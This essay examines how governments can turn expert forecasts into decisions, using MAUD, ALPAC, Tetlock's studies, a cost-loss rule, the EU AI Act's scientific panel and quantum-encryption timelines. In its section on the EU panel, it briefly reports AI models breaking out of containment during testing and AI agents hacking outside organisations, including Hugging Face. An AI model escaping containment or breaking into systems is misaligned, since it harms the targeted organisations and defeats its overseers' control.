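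When Britain's MAUD Committee assessed whether an atomic bomb could be built, nobody had achieved a nuclear chain reaction or separated more than a trace of uranium-235. But the committee had a well-tested theory and could commission the missing measurements. Physicists in Liverpool studied how readily uranium nuclei split, a group in Oxford worked out how to separate the isotopes, and industrial firms estimated the cost and timing of a plant. In July 1941 the committee reported that the bomb was "practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war". The members wrote that they had begun with more scepticism than belief.

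This was a verdict on future potential, and it was right. The details were much less accurate:

| | MAUD's estimate | The Hiroshima bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 25 pounds | about 140 pounds |
| Explosive power | 1,800 tons of TNT | about 15,000 tons of TNT |
| Ready | material by the end of 1943 | August 1945 |

The committee also estimated that a separation plant would cost about £5 million. The American bomb project as a whole cost about $2 billion, or £500 million at the exchange rate of the time. One member, Patrick Blackett, disagreed with his colleagues that Britain could finish by 1943, and he wanted to discuss the project with the Americans. His forecast of the date was the best, but readers would not have seen it if only the majority view had been published.

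The report reached Washington that autumn and helped persuade President Roosevelt's advisers to pursue a bomb seriously. Britain's experts had assessed the physics accurately enough to justify starting, but they badly underestimated the engineering.

### Machine translation

In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating some sixty Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machine translation in important fields might be a reality within three to five years. By 1964 it still wasn't, and the American government agencies funding the research wanted to know whether to continue. The National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee, known as ALPAC, of seven experts in computing, linguistics and psychology, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs.

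A 1966 expert report on machine translation examined what human translators cost, whether the government had enough of them, and how well readers understood machine translations. It concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human work. That was a well-supported description of the technology in 1966. Government agencies had plenty of translators, and people had to correct the machines' output before it was much use.

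But the report also forecast that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The evidence for this was much weaker, because the price of a translator in 1966 is a poor guide to what computers will do later. The forecast was right if "useful" means good translations of almost any text, which took decades, but wrong if rough or narrow translations count. The US Air Force was using a new system for Russian by 1970, and from 1977 a Canadian system translated weather bulletins from English into French every day.

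ALPAC mainly judged machine translation as it stood at the time, and it recommended support for basic research on language and for tools to help translators. Even so, its report led to the loss of most American funding for machine translation for more than a decade.

Neither committee's forecast was a fair test of foresight, because each affected the outcome. MAUD's conclusion that a bomb was feasible helped bring in the money needed to build one, and ALPAC's pessimism about machine translation led to cuts in funding that might have produced useful translation sooner. Forecasts by a panel that advises a government on AI will be hard to score for the same reason.

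### When expertise has helped

Knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on more than 80,000 forecasts made over about two decades by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They did better than briefly prepared students, but worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-informed outsiders. Forecasters who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one.

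Specialist knowledge helped MAUD's physicists more than it helped Tetlock's political experts, perhaps because the physicists could order measurements from Liverpool and politics has no equivalent. Expert judgement has generally been most useful when a reliable theory reduced the question to a few measurable quantities, or when the experts only had to compare a technology with what people already used. The shogi forecast suggests that expert judgement can also work over longer periods if the threshold is clear and progress is steady. It has been much less reliable at predicting what a technology will cost once factories, subsidies and competitors are involved, and at predicting breakthroughs that only people in a few laboratories can foresee.

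A transformative threshold usually combines these questions. In the vat example, a biochemist can calculate the chemical limits on the microbes' efficiency, but her guess at the price in 2045 is less reliable.

These conclusions rest partly on famous cases, which are a selected sample. People remember MAUD because the bomb worked, and ALPAC because translation software eventually became good. They seldom mention the Lexington Project, a group of scientists and engineers who met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1948. Its members judged that a nuclear-powered aircraft was feasible and would take about fifteen years and $1 billion. The United States spent roughly that much before President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

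The record can be badly distorted if failures are forgotten more often than successes. Suppose 100 committees declare a technology feasible and half of them are right. If historians write about 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, readers will hear of 40 correct verdicts and 5 wrong ones and conclude that such committees are right 89% of the time. Collections of mocked predictions, such as Ernest Rutherford's 1933 remark that atomic power was "moonshine", have the opposite bias. Despite doubts about its ratings, Japan's record is a better guide than either kind of story, because the organisers wrote down the topics before anyone knew which would come true and later counted the failures too.

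## Turning expert opinion into a decision

In 1941 even a modest chance that a uranium bomb would work was enough to justify the British government paying for more research, because Germany might have built one first, which would have been much worse than wasting the research budget. A government that waits until "most experts agree" counts the experts who say yes, but ignores how likely each of them thinks the outcome is and how bad a mistake would be.

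### The probability that justifies acting

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on helping wheat farmers change over before vat flour takes their market. If vat flour never becomes cheap, the government has wasted the money. If it does become cheap and the government has done nothing, the farmers suffer $10 billion of damage that the programme would have prevented. The cost of acting needlessly, C, is therefore $1 billion. The loss from failing to act, L, is $9 billion, which is the $10 billion of damage minus the $1 billion the government saved by not running the programme.

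Let p be the probability that the vat will cross the threshold. Compared with making the right choice, the government can expect to lose (1 − p) × C by acting and p × L by waiting. Acting is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + L).

Here the trigger is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%. The food chemist gave vat flour a 20% chance by 2035, which is above the trigger, so the government should act even though she thinks vat flour will probably miss that date.

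| Loss from failing to act (L) | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| C ÷ 9 | 90% |
| C | 50% |
| 3 × C | 25% |
| 9 × C | 10% |
| 99 × C | 1% |

A trigger of 50% is right only if acting before the threshold is reached is as bad as failing to act once it has been. A government considering closing its wheat farms for good, for example, might reasonably want to be 90% sure first.

Preparing only for the majority's forecast can also leave a government unprepared for a future that many experts expect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that 54% of the foreign-policy experts surveyed expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to develop the most advanced AI by 2035, while 46% expected only a few to be able to. Preparing for only one outcome would make sense if preparing for both were very expensive,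 but a 54–46 split alone doesn't justify it.

The rule is limited because it treats the decision as now or never, when the government could often take a cheap step first and learn more before spending the rest. Planning the farm programme might cost only $10 million, so the government could start planning at a much lower probability than it would need to start the programme itself.

The rule is also little help when L is enormous. If L is a million times C, the trigger is about one in a million, and experts can't judge such small probabilities reliably. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment on human extinction, the median answers to the two versions of the question fell on opposite sides of that trigger.

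### What a vote is worth

If 30% of experts say that a technology has crossed a threshold, it doesn't follow that the probability is 30%. Suppose ten experts each say "yes" if they think it more likely than not:

| What the ten experts believe | Share saying "yes" | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three give 55% and seven give 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Three give 95% and seven give 45% | 30% | 60% |
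| All ten give 40% | 0% | 40% |

Everyone on the last panel votes against, yet the panel's average probability is 40%, four times the 10% trigger. Anthropic's staff poll had the same weakness. Its lowest option covered everything below 50%, so the results couldn't separate answers above 10% from answers below it.

A decision-maker who has only the vote can still treat it as evidence. Suppose she starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, and three of the ten experts say yes. If such a vote is three times as likely when the threshold has been crossed as when it hasn't, she multiplies the odds by three to get 3 to 4, a probability of 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 43%. That is enough to act if L is nine times C, even though most of the experts said no.

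With that trigger, however, she should have acted at 20%, before anyone voted. The vote changes her decision only if it moves her across the trigger. For example, if L is only twice C, the trigger is 33%, so she should wait at 20% and act at 43%. The table shows how much depends on the assumed ratio:

| How many times as likely the vote is if the threshold has been crossed | Updated probability | Act if L is more than |
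|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | 0.8% | 120 × C |
| 1/3 | 8% | 12 × C |
| 1 | 20% | 4 × C |
| 2 | 33% | 2 × C |
| 3 | 43% | 1.3 × C |
| 10 | 71% | 0.4 × C |

The right ratio depends on how readily the experts say yes. Suppose they are cautious, and each says yes 40% of the time when the threshold has been crossed and 10% of the time when it hasn't. If they judge independently, three yes votes and seven no votes have a ratio of

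(0.4 ÷ 0.1)³ × (0.6 ÷ 0.9)⁷ ≈ 3.7,

so the vote is a warning. If each expert instead says yes 70% of the time when it has been crossed and 30% of the time when it hasn't, the ratio is (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³ × (0.3 ÷ 0.7)⁷ ≈ 1/30, and the same vote is strong reassurance. Correlated errors would usually bring both ratios closer to 1.

Organisers could estimate the ratio by having the panel vote on questions with known answers. Asking each expert for a probability instead of a vote would be simpler.

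### Who has to prove what

Rules that rely on experts also have to settle what happens when the experts can't agree. Three recent examples put the burden of proof in different places:

| Rule | Who has to persuade the experts or the decider | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts under the EU's AI Act | panel members who suspect a danger | no alert |
| Statement on Superintelligence | people who want to build it | the ban stays |
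| "Cannot rule out" standards | people who want fewer safeguards | the safeguards stay |

On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel to help enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission says the members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

The panel can send regulators a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" (Article 90, ai-act-law.eu) that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk (*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. After an alert, the Commission can demand documents from the company, test the model and request changes.

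Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission's AI Office then has two weeks to open an investigation, take another measure, or close the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when it receives the answer. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. This request needs the support of only a third of the members, or 20 of 60, but the AI Office can refuse it.

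No alert seems to have become public yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, lists the panel's work and doesn't mention one. The panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, which cover every case of a model breaking out of containment. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that AI agents hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

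The Commission had once expected to rely on alerts much more. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it planned to depend on them for a year, until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months nobody could send one.

"Reason to suspect" is a suitably low standard, because a mistaken alert takes up some of regulators' time and gives a company some paperwork, while a missed danger could do far more harm. Requiring a majority makes it harder for a few members to harass a company, and regulators would find an alert from 31 experts hard to ignore. But a majority rule works well only if members vote on whether there is reason for suspicion. If they vote on whether the model is dangerous, the panel will send no alert even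 when every member sees a 40% chance of disaster.

Specialist knowledge is another problem, because perhaps only a few of the 60 members can judge evidence about biological weapons, and they would have to persuade more than twenty colleagues from other fields. Letting a third of the members send an alert would be more consistent, since an alert may first lead to a request for information, which a third can already make.

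In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

The case for this burden of proof is that nobody could undo a disaster, while lifting the ban too late would only delay the benefits. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, reasoned in a similar way after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the panel's uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

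One objection is that the condition might never be met. Scientists may not be able to agree that a system is safe before anyone has built and tested it, and a minority who dislike the technology for other reasons could block a consensus indefinitely. If superintelligence would cure diseases, people would die of them during the delay, so C isn't small.

The wording could also let the ban end too early. Suppose 95 of 100 scientists agree that superintelligence will probably be safe, but each of them sees a 10% chance of disaster. Their agreement could count as a broad consensus and end the ban. But if a disaster would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, the ban should stay until the probability of disaster falls below 1%. The condition would be clearer if it specified which scientists count and the maximum acceptable risk, rather than asking for consensus.

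**"Cannot rule out" standards.** In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give significant help to people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model needed the safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological weapons with its ChatGPT agent that July.

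This standard protects the public when experts underestimate a model, as they did with the virology test. It also does little harm if the safeguards only block a few legitimate questions about viruses. Taken literally, though, it would apply to every model, since nobody can rule anything out completely. In practice a company must have some small probability in mind, and outsiders can't check its decision unless it publishes the figure.

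Few companies come close to doing that. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds relied on words that nobody can measure, such as "severe". The scores involve judgement and cover what companies wrote rather than what they did, but a vague policy is still a problem if regulators have to enforce it.

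Companies also require different evidence before safeguards apply. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Harm is usually harder to show than ability, so people who want safeguards have more to prove under Google DeepMind's wording.

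Expected harm is still useful for choosing the trigger, because it depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor for the type of release. Suppose L is nine times C for a model that anyone can use through the company's website. If releasing it only to vetted customers cuts L to a fifth, the trigger rises from 10% to 36%. If letting anyone download it triples L, the trigger falls to under 4%. (These factors are invented.)

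A company may still set the trigger too high, because it bears most of C in lost customers while other people would suffer most of L. This is a good reason to have a regulator set the trigger.

### When to replace today's encryption

The threshold for a code-breaking quantum computer is more precise than those in most questions about AI. Banks, hospitals and governments protect data with encryption that a large enough quantum computer could break. None exists yet, and *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, describes the gap between current machines and one that could do this as large. But a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once such a computer exists, so organisations have to decide years ahead.

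Since 2019, the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation, has published an annual poll asking experts when somebody will build a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, in under 24 hours. In the latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani), 26 experts gave such a computer an average probability of 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. The averages are ranges because the experts chose from bands such as "30% to 70%". The lower averages use the bottom of each band and the higher ones use the top.

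The consultant Marin Ivezic's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* (2026) breaks down the experts' estimates. Seven experts put the chance of the machine arriving within ten years at 5% or less, six put it between 5% and 30%, seven chose the middle band, and six put it above 70%. A decision-maker who acts only when most experts call the machine likely within ten years would therefore not act yet, although even the lower average is nearly three times a 10% trigger.

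Michele Mosca, who co-wrote the report, proposed a simple rule for deciding when to replace encryption. An organisation should act if

X + Y > Z,

where X is the number of years its data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it needs to replace its encryption, and Z is the number of years until the machine exists. Suppose a tax office must keep returns secret for seven years and needs four years to migrate. A return that it sends with the old encryption on the last day of the migration must stay secret until eleven years from now. If the machine arrives before then, a spy can read the return while it still matters.

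Nobody knows Z, so the tax office has to choose a date from the forecast. Fitting a smooth curve (a Weibull distribution, often used for waiting times) through the 10-year and 15-year averages gives these rough figures:

| How to read the experts' bands | 10% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of each band | 5.5 years | 15 years |
| Halfway between the two averages | 4 years | 12.5 years |
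| Top of each band | 3 years | 10 years |

The 10% dates are less reliable than the medians because they lie outside the period that the curve was fitted to. With the figures from the middle row, the choice of date changes the tax office's decision:

| Data | X | Y | X + Y | Using the median (12.5 years) | Using the 10% date (4 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert tickets | a few weeks | 2 years | about 2 years | wait | wait |
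| Tax returns | 7 years | 4 years | 11 years | wait | act |
| Medical records | 30 years | 6 years | 36 years | act | act |

Using the median date makes sense only if a needless migration is as bad as a leak. Under the cost–loss rule, if L is nine times C, the office should use the 10% date instead. On the middle curve, the machine has about a 43% chance of arriving within eleven years, so the tax office should act if a leak would be more than about 1.3 times as bad as migrating too early. That seems very likely, because the office will probably have to replace its encryption eventually, and migrating too early would add only the extra cost of doing it sooner.

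One reason to wait is that newer encryption has had less testing. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for protecting data against quantum computers, in about an hour on an ordinary processor. An organisation can reduce this risk by using old and new encryption together, so that a spy has to break both. Waiting is harder to justify for the medical records, which must stay secret for so long that messages recorded today are probably already at risk. The hospital should protect these records first.

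Some governments have set deadlines. Ivezic reports that Canada wants federal departments to finish migrating their high-priority systems by the end of 2031, about six years after the poll. On the middle curve, the machine has roughly a 19% chance of arriving by then, and the risk is higher for data that must stay secret after that date. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Europol and US GAO Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats* that Europol and the US Government Accountability Office both urged faster migration in October 2026.

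### How far to trust the quantum poll

The ten-year averages rose sharply from 14% and 34% in the previous edition. Ivezic warns that this may be noise, because the number of respondents fell from 32 to 26 and the bands are wide. An expert who moves from the 5–30% band to the 30–70% band raises the higher average by only about 1.5 points, so a few experts changing their minds can't explain the 15-point rise, which would take ten such moves. Changes in who answered the survey might explain it.

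Ivezic also notes that none of the respondents was based in China, and that the poll doesn't ask about elliptic-curve encryption, which probably takes a smaller quantum computer to break. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca's company, evolutionQ, sells protection against quantum computers. Ivezic has commercial interests too, since he runs a quantum consulting firm and recommends his own forecasting tool over the poll.

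Other forecasts suggest how much the date depends on the source. Project Eleven (2026), a company that works to protect cryptocurrencies from quantum computers, puts the machine's arrival at 2033 in its main scenario, 2030 in its early one and 2042 in its late one. In *Aaronson Warns*, Ivezic (2026) reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning that hardware experts now expect the machine by around 2029. *Quantum Horizon*, by contrast, treats even 2035 as optimistic.

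The tax office doesn't have to settle this dispute, because even if the true chance of a machine within eleven years were only 15%, about a third of the middle curve's figure, it would still be above a 10% trigger.

### Writing the procedure down

More than 70% of the Council on Foreign Relations' experts said that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for changes in how governments control AI. To act before an accident, a government has to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough. The tax office could write its rule like this:

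The head of security decides whether to start replacing our encryption, and starts if the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within eleven years is above 10%. She publishes her decision with the full range of the experts' answers and the reasons of those who disagree. She reviews it every March, and within a month if a credible study halves the estimated size of the machine needed. If anyone factors a 128-bit number on a quantum computer, she starts at once, regardless of the latest poll.

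Naming the decider prevents a common confusion. Stelling and colleagues found that most AI companies' policies didn't make clear who made the final decision or who could veto it. The decider should also set the trigger before she sees the poll. A physicist can estimate when the machine will arrive, but has no special knowledge of how much a leak of tax returns matters compared with the cost of migrating.

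Publishing dissent protects against a majority that has missed something. Most of the MAUD Committee, for example, accepted a date for the bomb that Patrick Blackett rightly doubted. The EU's regulation doesn't require the panel to publish dissent. If 25 members voted for an alert and 35 didn't, the public might never learn that 25 experts saw reason to suspect a danger. The panel could fix this in its own rules of procedure by publishing the count and the minority's reasons, with confidential details removed.

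A fixed review date keeps an old poll from guiding decisions for years, but an annual review can still be too slow. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By May 2025 the estimate had fallen below a million, and after the poll closed, another paper lowered it to below 100,000 under aggressive assumptions. Each of these papers would have triggered an early review under the tax office's rule. The rule should also state what happens if nobody carries out the review. The sensible default is to keep a safeguard against a large loss in place.

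Measurements should be able to override the poll, especially when a public breakthrough gives good reason to start migrating. A year with little public progress is a poor reason to stop, because some of the work may be secret. Of the 22 experts who answered the poll's question about secret research, a majority thought it could shift the date by two years or more.
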